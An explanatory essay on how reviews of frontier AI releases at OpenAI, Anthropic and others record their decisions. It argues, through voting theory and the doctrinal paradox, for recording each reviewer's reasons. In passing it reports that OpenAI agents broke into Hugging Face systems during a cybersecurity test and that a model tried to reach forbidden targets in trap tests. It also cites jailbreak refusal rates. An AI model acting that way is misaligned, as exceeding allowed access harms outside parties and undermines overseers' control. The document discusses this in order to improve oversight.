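# Publishing reasons or only outcomes: how reviews of AI releases record their decisions

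## Who reviews AI releases and what they publish

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Few companies build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Before a company offers a new model to customers, its staff test the model for abilities that could do great damage in the wrong hands, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. They also test whether the model stays within its instructions. The companies mostly make the release decision themselves, under policies they wrote.

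The outcome, or what the decision-makers decided, can be release, release with conditions, limited release, delay or refusal. OpenAI's Astra models had several of these outcomes in autumn 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on September 1, reported that OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections around the model. The company would now release Astra but limit its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. It released the model two days later, along with *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives as an example of a model the company withholds when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

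A review body is any committee, board or office that approves, vetoes or advises on a release decision. Inside a company, staff run the tests and write them up. A group of senior people reads the write-up and gives advice, an executive decides, and a committee of the board of directors oversees the process and can sometimes overrule the executive. Outside evaluators, usually research organisations with special access to the model, contribute tests and criticism but have no vote. Governments may also take part. In 2026 the US government reviewed some models before their release.

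Everyone higher up in a release review depends on the testing staff, whose status at OpenAI is disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies the report and says the team still exists.

### How the companies decide

OpenAI describes its procedure in its *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2025, and Anthropic describes its own in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4. Both use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. But in September,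 OpenAI still judged Astra by the existing thresholds.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group, which the company's leadership appoints | Internal experts draft the risk assessment; other staff, and usually outside experts, comment |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
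| Who can stop it | The board can reverse a decision; its Safety and Security Committee shares the power to delay a release | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in one kind of case |
| Written record | The group's "decision and reasoning"; a justification for accepting the remaining risk | A Risk Report, with the reasoning on risks and benefits |
| What the public gets | Test results, safeguards for the more dangerous models, and reasoning for the deployment decision, subject to redaction | A system card with each release; a redacted Risk Report every three to six months |
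| Who may read more | The board; employees can ask for a summary | The board, the Trust and at least 200 employees; outside reviewers in some cases |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works from two documents. The group uses the Capabilities Report, which compiles the test results, to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well those protections work, and the risk that remains. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. Members serve one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a recommendation does not need majority support.

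The group only advises. Under the framework, the leadership can decide without it, and the group has no ability to "filibuster". The board acts as the check on the leadership. When the Safety and Security Committee became independent in September 2024, OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair, and Adam D'Angelo of the website Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman as members. Together with the full board, the committee has authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

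The clause on internal records in OpenAI's framework covers the reports that go to the advisory group and the group's own decision and reasoning. It does not require the same record from a chief executive who departs from the group's advice, which is when a later reader would most want an explanation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to satisfy Californian and European law, narrows this gap. Under it, OpenAI documents a justification for why a model's risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". This is more useful than a bare statement of confidence because someone can later check whether those conditions have come about. However, the clause commits OpenAI only to documenting the justification, not to publishing it.

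How much the advisory group sees is also less clear than it was. The Preparedness Framework has the group review every deployment in scope, including every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. In November 2026, OpenAI described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public, and wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The word "may" could simply reflect the larger number of checkpoints, most of which come well before release, or it could equally mean that review by the group has become optional.

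At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows for deployment. The approval procedure has no rule for disagreements between them. They must then promptly send their decision, the Risk Report and the internal feedback on it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects part of the board and has no financial stake in the company. An employee's objection can therefore reach people who did not make the decision. OpenAI's framework has no comparable provision for passing an adviser's separate view upward.

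Anthropic's board and the Trust must explicitly approve a Risk Report, not just be notified, when a major part of the case for release is that the model adds little to the danger rival models already pose. Anthropic calls this argument marginal risk analysis. The rule makes sense because every developer can make this argument, and each release could be used to excuse the next. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a rival's unprotected release only if it publicly acknowledges doing so and stays more protective than the rival.

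Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta published similar policies in 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allowed general release of a model that had reached one of its thresholds only after a corporate governance body judged the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a risk is acceptable. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework left the decision to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates, who worked from a written recommendation. Microsoft also promised to publish information about a model's capabilities, limits and risk classification. Meta's Frontier AI Framework gave the decision to a leadership team that could approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Companies revise these policies often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so the 2025 texts may not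 describe what the three companies do now.

### Evidence and reasons

A developer usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards, with a new model or shortly before it. The card presents evidence but need not explain the release decision. The reasons for a decision consist of the standard the review body applied, the evidence it relied on, and why it concluded that the evidence met or missed the standard. A company can publish a lot of evidence but say very little about the standard or how it reached its conclusion, and this omission is hard to notice in a long document full of percentages.

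*Path to Astra* previews Astra's system card. It is a useful example because OpenAI defends two conclusions in it and treats them differently. One is that Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two thresholds, and OpenAI publishes the standard for that conclusion. A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

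As evidence, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials under expert supervision, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system. Because OpenAI published its standard, readers can compare this evidence with it and object that one browser and one operating system are perhaps not yet "many" critical systems, in which case OpenAI erred on the side of caution.

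The other conclusion, which allowed Astra's release, was that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The evidence for this is also specific. In tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps modelled on an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of those trials, and Astra did so in none.

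The post does not define what result would be sufficient. The score of 91.5%, compared with 59% for an older model, shows improvement but not that the result is good enough. The model itself let 8.5% of the test requests through. OpenAI also uses automatic classifiers and account monitoring, but gives no figure for how many of the remaining requests they would catch. The post does not mention the Safety Advisory Group, the board's committee, or who made the decision. OpenAI promises more detail on the tests in the system card, which would provide more evidence.

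The missing reasons might read like this invented example: "We required that no known attack get past all the layers. We accepted a refusal rate of 91.5% because the classifiers stopped every attack the model did not refuse." An outsider could then dispute the requirement or test the claim about the classifiers.

OpenAI probably has some such requirement on file. The Preparedness Framework instructs staff to identify, for each safeguard, a way to measure its efficacy and "an efficacy threshold". If staff followed it for Astra, OpenAI had the threshold in writing and left it out of the post. The framework describes the judgment about capabilities as holistic, and a single number may not decide these cases, but a holistic judgment also has reasons, such as which result weighed most, which weakness the group thought tolerable, and what would have changed its mind.

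OpenAI has been inconsistent about whether it promises to publish reasons or evidence. Its Preparedness Framework promises "our reasoning for the deployment decision", while *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the accompanying announcement, refers to publishing "Preparedness findings", which are evidence, with each frontier release. OpenAI moved closer to reasons in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI calls this an aspiration, and the guidelines concern training, which comes well before release.

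Anthropic's policy makes this distinction by dividing each Risk Report into two parts. The factual part covers threats, test results and safeguards. In the analysis, the company must explain "whether, and if so why" it believes the benefits justify the risks. The distinction matters more at Anthropic than it would elsewhere because Anthropic's standard is loose. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic asks developers to make "a strong argument" that a given harm will not follow, and it concedes that developers' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly. Test results alone settle little under such a standard, so a reviewer has to check the argument.

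Members of a group can also support the same outcome for different reasons. A ground is a reason that a member considers sufficient for the outcome. Suppose one adviser accepts Astra's release because only a few testers can use its most dangerous abilities, and another accepts it because a monitor can halt the model in the middle of a task. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases like this, where people agree on a result but not on the principle behind it. If the group stated publicly only that "the safeguards are sufficient", it would represent both advisers accurately, but readers would not learn either ground.

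### Four separate questions

People arguing for or against more openness about release decisions tend to treat four questions as one: whether anybody writes the reasons down, who may read them, when they may read them, and whether the document names the members of the review body.

The decision record is the document that a review body writes when it decides, whether or not outsiders ever see it. Without one, the body can later give only after-the-fact reasons, first written down after the decision was made or challenged. Under outcome-only publication, the body announces what it decided but not why, so outsiders can't tell whether it has a full record or none. The usual objections to publishing, that the details would help attackers or competitors, don't apply to writing a record that stays private.

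A developer can give different readers different versions of a report instead of keeping it entirely secret or making it entirely public. Anthropic shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all staff who hold its regular clearance, and it publishes a further redacted version. It commits to disclosing that each public redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. Outside reviewers can receive the report with only legally required redactions. This is close to sealed reasons, which are written in full and shown only to a named outside reader, such as an auditor, a court or a legislature's committee. The outside reviewers then publish their own commentary, including a view on whether the redactions were reasonable.

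The policy rarely makes such a review compulsory. It does so only when the report covers a model that could automate AI research to the degree the policy defines, and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Otherwise, a review happens only if the Trust requests one or the company chooses to have one. The Trust gained the power to make such requests in April 2026, according to Anthropic's list of changes.

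OpenAI ties its disclosures to major deployments, while Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and states that they will not accompany each new model. A customer may therefore have a model's system card on the first day but not the company's full weighing of risk and benefit until some months later. If a model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company promises an analysis when it deploys the model. External reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so under the present rules their criticism can arrive after the decision. Anthropic writes that it will try to move the review earlier.

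OpenAI named the members of its board committee when it set the committee up, but its framework describes the Safety Advisory Group only by role. Anthropic's policy assigns the decision to two offices, and anyone can find out who holds them. Whether to publish names matters most for a dissent, which is a member's recorded disagreement with the outcome or the reasons. A body can publish the substance of a dissent without the member's name, or keep both in its unpublished records. People who treat publishing the reasons and naming the dissenters as a single demand will probably get neither.

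### Outside audits and the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement named with Trump's preferred term for AI. NDTV Profit (September 2026), in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...*, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, but not Microsoft. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord also provides for a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

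An auditor under these terms answers a narrower question than a review body does. The auditor uses evidence to check whether a system behaves as designed and whether the controls around it work. A company could pass both checks and still have released the model for a bad reason or one it never recorded.

OpenAI took its first step under the accord on November 16, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, for this work, the four organisations receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including unfinished models, source code and training data. METR will study the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. These first assessments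 cover models in training and internal use, and none of the four organisations has a say over a release.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12. The terms he quotes from Apollo Research partly support his argument. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Apollo is more restricted than an ordinary colleague would be in using what employees tell it in conversation. It can publish such information only if OpenAI formally attests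 to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

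## Agreeing on the outcome without agreeing on the reasons

A review body usually has to decide by a deadline, and its members may disagree about what matters. A biologist, a security engineer and a lawyer can argue for years about how to weigh a small chance of disaster against a large everyday benefit, so they might never vote on a model if they had to settle that question first.

Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, described how judges who disagree about an abstraction move to something more specific, until they reach a result and a fairly narrow explanation that all of them can accept. One judge may value free speech because it serves democracy and another because it serves personal autonomy, yet both can rule that the police may not break up a peaceful march.

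Sunstein thinks this is an important source of social stability and a way for people with different convictions to show each other respect. A judge who loses the argument about the march loses one case without being told that her whole philosophy is wrong. The method also suits people who are short of time. He concedes that judges who decide on narrow grounds can treat similar cases differently without noticing, because nobody has worked out a principle that covers both. They can also agree on something unjust. He therefore leaves room for more ambitious theory when narrow agreements start to conflict or go wrong.

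Two members of a release review might agree that a model able to break into a hardened browser should go only to customers whose identity the company has checked. One believes this because she has weighed the benefits and drawbacks, the other because he thinks a company has a duty not to arm criminals. They share this low-level reason, and they will never have to choose between their philosophies because of a test result.

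But members of a release review sometimes agree only on the outcome, without sharing even a narrow reason for it. They then often disagree about facts, such as whether the safeguards work. Leaving factual reasons unstated is riskier than leaving philosophical ones unstated, because a factual claim that one member relied on can turn out to be false a month later.

### From judges to AI policy

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies Sunstein's idea to two loose groups of AI scholars. One worries mainly about present harms such as biased algorithms, and the other about dangers from much more capable future systems. The groups disagree about how much evidence should justify action and whether today's policy will still matter once the technology has changed. Stix and Maas propose that the groups set these disputes aside and press together for policies both want. For example, both could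 support norms of caution about publishing AI research, one group because criminals might exploit the research now and the other because it fears the open development of advanced systems later.

Stix and Maas support their proposal with illustrative examples from history. They suggest that a public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, two leading figures in nanotechnology, lost the field a chance to influence policy. The scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s largely agreed on concrete goals, and Stix and Maas credit them with preparing the way for the arms control treaty of 1972. These examples concern a coalition's influence on governments, and provide little evidence on whether a committee with real authority decides well when its members don't agree on their reasons.

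Stix and Maas recommend the method when the underlying disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. A release review only partly meets those conditions. The launch date makes the decision urgent, but the company picks the date and can move it, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. And another month of testing would often show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

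They acknowledge drawbacks, most of which also apply to release reviews. An agreement that skips the underlying dispute can be brittle, because the parties don't know how far it extends and a later question may divide them without warning. Agreeing too early can also cut short a conversation that would have led everyone to prefer a different policy. They worry most about a carelessly worded agreement that settles on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", when it should have named a certification scheme with particular tests. The parties then stop arguing about principles without having agreed on a concrete policy. A committee that agrees only that a model's safeguards are "sufficient" has much the same problem.

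### Shared reasons and converging reasons

Political philosophers disagree about whether people who accept a decision for different reasons have really agreed. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas says they have not. In *Between Facts and Norms*, he distinguishes a consensus, which rests on reasons that convince everyone in the same way, from a compromise, which each party may accept for its own reasons. A compromise can be fair, but the parties may have learned only how much each side could get. For Habermas, a consensus gives people some reason to think the arguments behind it are good, because they have tested one another's arguments and been persuaded by the same ones.

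The American philosophers Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier defend a view they call convergence, which holds that a law is justified to the public if each person has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to accept it. People need not share each other's reasons, but they must be able to see why a given consideration counts as a reason for the person who holds it. Gaus and Vallier argue that requiring shared reasons excludes many sincere convictions, especially religious ones, and requires a degree of agreement that free people rarely reach. Their critics reply that someone who wins your support with an argument she herself rejects is steering you rather than reasoning with you.

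This dispute is about laws that bind whole societies with many religions and moralities, so it applies only loosely to a committee of specialists. The case for convergence is strongest where people differ in their values. If one reviewer believes that a model is below a threshold and another believes that it is above, they disagree about a fact, and respect for pluralism doesn't change that one of them is wrong.

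Still, neither view gives much support to a body that keeps no record of its members' reasons. A follower of Habermas needs to know whether the members accepted the same arguments, while a follower of Gaus and Vallier needs to know whether each member still has a sufficient reason. A member whose only reason no longer holds does not have one.

### Three reviewers, three grounds

An invented case shows how this can happen. Ada, Bram and Cleo review a new model, and their rules allow release on any one of three grounds:

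- A: the model is below the capability threshold.
- B: the safeguards would be good enough even if the model were above it.
- C: models with equal capability are already public, so this one adds little danger.

Each reviewer accepts exactly one ground and rejects the other two.

| | A: below threshold | B: safeguards suffice | C: already public | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | no | no | yes |
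| Bram | no | yes | no | yes |
| Cleo | no | no | yes | yes |
| Vote | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 3–0 |

The body releases the model unanimously. But an accurate joint statement of the majority's views would be very odd: "We find that the model is not below the threshold, that its safeguards do not suffice and that nothing equal to it is public. We release it." No committee would publish that. The body would probably announce only the outcome, or use a phrase vague enough to cover every member's reasons.

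A month later, a better test shows that the model is above the threshold after all. Ada no longer has a reason to support release, so the vote would now be 2–1 in favor. Then outside researchers find that the public models Cleo had in mind are much weaker than their makers claimed. This removes Cleo's reason too, and the vote would be 2–1 against release. The model is still on sale, and someone who consults an outcome-only record still finds a unanimous decision, with no way to learn from it that either discovery mattered.

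Other committees could have produced the same 3–0 vote and reacted to the same two discoveries quite differently.

| Committee | At release | After A fails | After C fails as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member accepts a different ground | 3–0 | 2–1 | 1–2 |
| All members accept only A | 3–0 | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| All members accept A, B and C | 3–0 | 3–0 | 3–0 |

Readers couldn't tell these committees apart from a list of grounds that didn't give the number of reviewers who accepted each one. Ada, Bram and Cleo's committee and the one whose members accept everything could both report that they relied on A, B and C. A reader who learned that A and C had failed would conclude in both cases that B still supported the release, even though two of the three reviewers on Ada, Bram and Cleo's committee never believed B.

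Their vote was not necessarily a mistake from the start. Suppose that each ground had an even chance of being true before the review, that each reviewer judges any ground correctly 70% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. Each ground got one yes and two noes. The yes cancels one of the noes, and the remaining no leaves the ground with a 30% chance of being true. Only one ground has to be true for the release to be justified, so the chance that it was justified is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. When A fails the chance drops to 51%, and when C also fails it drops to 30%.

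So the three reviewers were more likely right than wrong, though 66% is poor odds if the danger is a catastrophe. If all three had accepted A and rejected the other arguments, the same assumptions would give the release a 94% chance of being justified, but refuting A alone would lower that to about 14%. Relying on different arguments gives the committee some protection against a single error, but it also means that most of the committee rejected each argument for the release.

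Which procedure applies can also depend on who relied on which ground. Ground C is the argument Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, which triggers its special approval rule. If Ada, Bram and Cleo worked under such a rule, a record of "3–0 for release" would not show whether it had been triggered.

### When every premise wins and release loses

The opposite can happen when a release must meet several conditions. Suppose the three reviewers review another model, which they may release only if the tests brought out its full abilities and the safeguards are adequate for those abilities.

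| | Tests reliable? | Safeguards suffice? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | yes | yes |
| Bram | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Vote | 2–1 | 2–1 | 1–2 |

A majority of the three reviewers thinks the tests are reliable, and a majority thinks the safeguards suffice, but a majority votes against release. This happens even though each reviewer has reasoned correctly from their own beliefs, because only Ada holds both majority beliefs.

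The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this pattern in courts and named it the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) repeats their example, in which three judges must hold a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two judges find that the contract was valid, and a different pair finds that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract. Only one judge believes both, so a vote on liability clears the defendant, while separate votes on the two premises make him liable.

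*Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) gives a real example of this from the US Supreme Court, the 1991 coerced-confession case *Arizona v. Fulminante*. Five of the nine justices held that the police informant had coerced the defendant's confession. A different group of five held that using it at the trial had not been harmless. Only four held both, so a simple vote on the result would have let the conviction stand. Justice Anthony Kennedy did not think the confession was coerced, but he accepted the majority's finding on that point, and his vote gave the defendant a new trial.

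Ada, Bram and Cleo's unanimous release is a version of the same paradox, which List and Pettit point out can arise with "or" as well as with "and". In one of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Two of the three employees accept each premise, but every employee rejects one, so all three vote against the purchase. If you swap every yes and no in this example, you get the three reviewers and their grounds.

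How often this happens in practice is uncertain, and *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) calls it unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern outside the mathematics. As a rough estimate, if three committee members judged two premises by coin toss, the paradox would appear in 6 of the 64 possible patterns of votes, or about 9%. Both premises win a majority in 16 of those patterns, so when the committee endorses both, most of its members would still oppose release 6 times out of 16. With three premises, that rises to 42 times out of 64. Real colleagues read the same test results and talk to each other, so their judgments agree more often than coin tosses do, and the true rates are probably lower. But a release decision can easily depend on five or six premises, which pushes the rates up.

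### Voting on outcomes or on premises

A committee in this position can let its members reason privately and count their votes on the outcome, or it can count votes on each premise and derive the outcome from the results. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) quotes Kornhauser and Sager's admission that there was "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed". They suggested that judges who run into the paradox should hold a separate vote on which method to use.

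If the body votes on outcomes, no majority has to endorse a release that it considers unsafe. Voting on premises gives the body a coherent set of reasons to record, which others can check later, but it also lets members vote tactically. Bram believes the tests are reliable, but because he wants to block the second model, he could vote that they aren't and make that premise fail.

Which method is more cautious depends on the rule for release. If release requires several conditions together, anyone who votes for release must accept every condition, so a majority for release is also a majority for each condition. But each condition can win a majority without a majority favouring release, so voting on outcomes is at least as strict as voting on premises. If any one ground is enough for release, voting on premises is at least as strict. A body that wanted to err towards caution under both kinds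 of rule could require both that a majority vote for release and that the premises that win majorities support it. Such a body would have released neither of the models above, but it would also sometimes refuse safe models.

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can avoid the choice if it meets a few modest conditions. The rule must work for any combination of consistent individual opinions, treat all members alike, and treat all propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same support get the same verdict. The group's resulting views must also be complete (the group takes a position on every question), consistent, and closed under logic (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts).

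The two-premise table is enough to prove the result for three members. Two members accept that the tests are reliable, two accept that the safeguards suffice, and two accept that these conditions don't both hold. All three propositions have equal support, so a rule that treats members and propositions alike must accept all of them or reject all of them. If it accepts them all, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires the group to accept that the tests are unreliable, that the safeguards don't suffice, and that both conditions hold, which is also a contradiction. The proof doesn't depend on majority voting, so changing the number of votes needed for acceptance won't help.

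Groups have to give something up, and List and Pettit go through what they give up in practice. One option is to let a single person decide. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does something like this, because its chair makes any final decision the group needs. The chair's views may be coherent, but an explanation based on them might not describe anyone else's reasoning.

Members can also talk until their opinions are similar enough that they can be arranged in a row, say from most to least trusting of the company's evidence, with all the yeses at one end and all the noes at the other on every question. They can still disagree on some questions. With an odd number of members, the middle member is then on the winning side of every vote, so the group's views are as consistent as that member's. A group that includes Bram and Cleo can't be arranged this way, because each trusts exactly what the other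 doubts.

Or the group can decide some questions first and let those answers settle the rest, which is a form of voting on premises. This works only if members agree on which questions come first. A member who is more sure that a model is dangerous than she is of any particular test will start from the danger and infer that the tests are flawed.

Finally, the group can stop insisting on an answer to everything and endorse only what a large majority accepts. With two premises and one outcome to vote on, consistency is guaranteed only if endorsing a proposition requires the support of more than two-thirds of the members, which on a committee of three means all of them. List and Pettit warn that a group which acts only when its members largely agree would usually get nothing done, "in a state of suspended animation". This objection is serious for a government that has to pass a budget but weaker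 for a body whose default is to keep testing an unreleased model, although every week of delay would cost the company money.

In a later article, *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, Christian List describes two extremes in how groups make decisions. On the "minimal liberal account", a group decides only what to do and its members keep their reasons private. On the "comprehensive deliberative account", the group also decides collectively on its reasons. Most real bodies fall somewhere in between, and a review body can too. It can vote on the outcome and have each member give a reason, which the decision record can list beside the vote.

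### What a stated reason commits a body to

The paradox can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that decides by majority in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it must decide in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier decisions limit which answers are consistent. A review body that explains its releases limits its later decisions in the same way.

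Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is more general than the outcome it supports. "We release this model" concerns one model, but "We release this model because it refused nine out of ten jailbreak attempts" also applies to next year's model if that model refuses nine out of ten. Anyone who gives a reason therefore commits to treating the next case it covers in the same way. The commitment isn't absolute, since a review body can point to a relevant difference or admit that its earlier reason was wrong. But it owes an explanation that a body publishing only outcomes would not owe.

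The main argument for stating reasons is that readers can then hold the review body to what it said, developers can see what the next model will have to achieve, and members have to ask whether they would accept their own argument in a case where they disliked the result. Schauer thought a duty to give reasons might help most where people suspect decision-makers of bias, self-interest, haste or too little reflection. A company reviewing its own product shortly before launch invites at least some of those suspicions.

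The same commitment is also the best argument for withholding reasons. A body may be confident about the current model without knowing what the next one will be like. If it announces that a refusal rate of 90% is enough, and attackers then learn to automate their attempts, it will regret committing to that number. Schauer noted that much of the legal system works without reasons. Juries return only verdicts, trial judges say "sustained" or "overruled", and the US Supreme Court turns away most appeals without explanation. But trial judges rule on objections within seconds, and the Supreme Court turns away thousands of cases a year, so they have little time to explain each decision. A developer releases only a handful of major models a year, after weeks of testing, so it can't give the same justification.

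The difficulty is greater for a divided committee. If Ada, Bram and Cleo published A, B and C as the committee's reasons, they would bind it to three general rules, and two of the three members reject each one. Cleo's rule, "We may release anything that is already public elsewhere," would do the most damage because it would apply to every later model whose capabilities a careless competitor had already released. The committee could avoid this by attributing each reason to the members who hold it, by name or anonymously, so that readers don't mistake one reviewer's view for a policy.

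American judges can also agree on an outcome for different reasons and write separate opinions, but courts have found it hard to say afterwards what rule such a case sets. Since *Marks v. United States* (1977), when no single rationale has majority support on the Supreme Court, lower courts are supposed to follow the narrowest ground that justices supporting the outcome relied on. This works when one ground fits inside another. None of A, B and C fits inside the others, so a later committee could not identify a narrowest one.

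How much a reason commits a review body to also depends on its wording. The judges Sunstein describes limit their commitments by explaining their decisions narrowly, and a review body can do the same. For example, it could write, "We release the model to these testers because a monitor can halt it in the middle of a task." This reason applies to few later cases, but it does constrain the body in those. "We release the model because its safeguards are sufficient" sounds like a broad principle but commits the body to almost nothing, because the body can call the next set of safeguards sufficient or insufficient as it likes. Such vague wording loses the benefit of stating a reason and is less honest than giving none.

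### Finding out how deep an agreement goes

Members may not know that their reasons differ. When a colleague says "I'm comfortable with release," people tend to assume the colleague shares their reasons, and a committee under time pressure has little incentive to check. A few questions before the vote would reveal most of these differences.

The most useful way to find out whether members agree on the reasons is to ask each one what finding would reverse his or her vote. Ada would name a test result that placed the model above the threshold, Bram a jailbreak that got past every safeguard, and Cleo the discovery that the public models were weaker than advertised. Their different answers show that they support release on different grounds. The staff can also use the answers to decide what to watch for after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already asks for such a list, but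 only for the justification as a whole, and a committee whose members have different reasons would need one from each of them. A member who can't think of any finding that would change her vote either would support release whatever the evidence or hasn't yet worked out why she supports it.

The chair can then ask what would happen if each ground failed, one at a time: "Suppose we learned tomorrow that the model is above the threshold. Who would still release it?" The number of grounds that must fail before release loses its majority is a crude measure of how robust the decision is. That number is two for Ada, Bram and Cleo (any two would do), and one for a committee whose members all rely on the same test. The measure assumes that the grounds are independent, which they may not be. If one contractor ran both the capability tests and the safeguard tests, a single mistake could invalidate both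 A and B.

It also helps for members to say how they would vote if the model were somewhat more capable, or if the company planned to publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone could then run without the company's monitoring). If the weights were to be published, Bram should vote no, because he relies on safeguards that the company operates itself. Ada should still vote yes, because the model would be as far below the threshold as before. Members can use such cases to look for the hidden boundaries that worried Stix and Maas, and to see what their reasons would commit them to before writing any of them down.

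Members can also say whether they accept each colleague's reason, reject it but find it reasonable, or think it plainly mistaken. If Bram thinks the evidence on the threshold is closely balanced and Ada read it a little generously, the committee can probably leave the disagreement unresolved. If he thinks Ada misread the test report, the committee should reread the report before it votes, because one of them has made an error that the other could quickly correct.

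## Writing the decision record

A committee will soon forget its answers to these questions unless someone writes them down. An outsider who reads the record a year later should be able to tell what the committee decided, why each member agreed, and whether those reasons still hold.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the nearest thing to an official template. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The EU has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer that signs the code gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on sale. Under "Reasons for proceeding", the developer justifies the risks, lists the conditions under which that justification would fail (which OpenAI's *Frontier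 Governance Framework* also requires), and describes how it reached the decision. The AI Office can let a developer deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the developer promptly sends an interim version containing the reasons, so the reasons may arrive before most of the test results.

The code treats the developer as a single decision-maker. Its list of contents doesn't include the views of individual members, so a review body has to add those itself.

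### What to write down

The record should start with the exact question the members voted on, because the same person can answer "Is this model safe?" differently from "May we offer this model to 40 named testers from Monday?" A good example comes from staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the five-member body that regulates civilian nuclear power. *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025) opens by separating the changes that need the commissioners' approval from those the staff are only telling them about.

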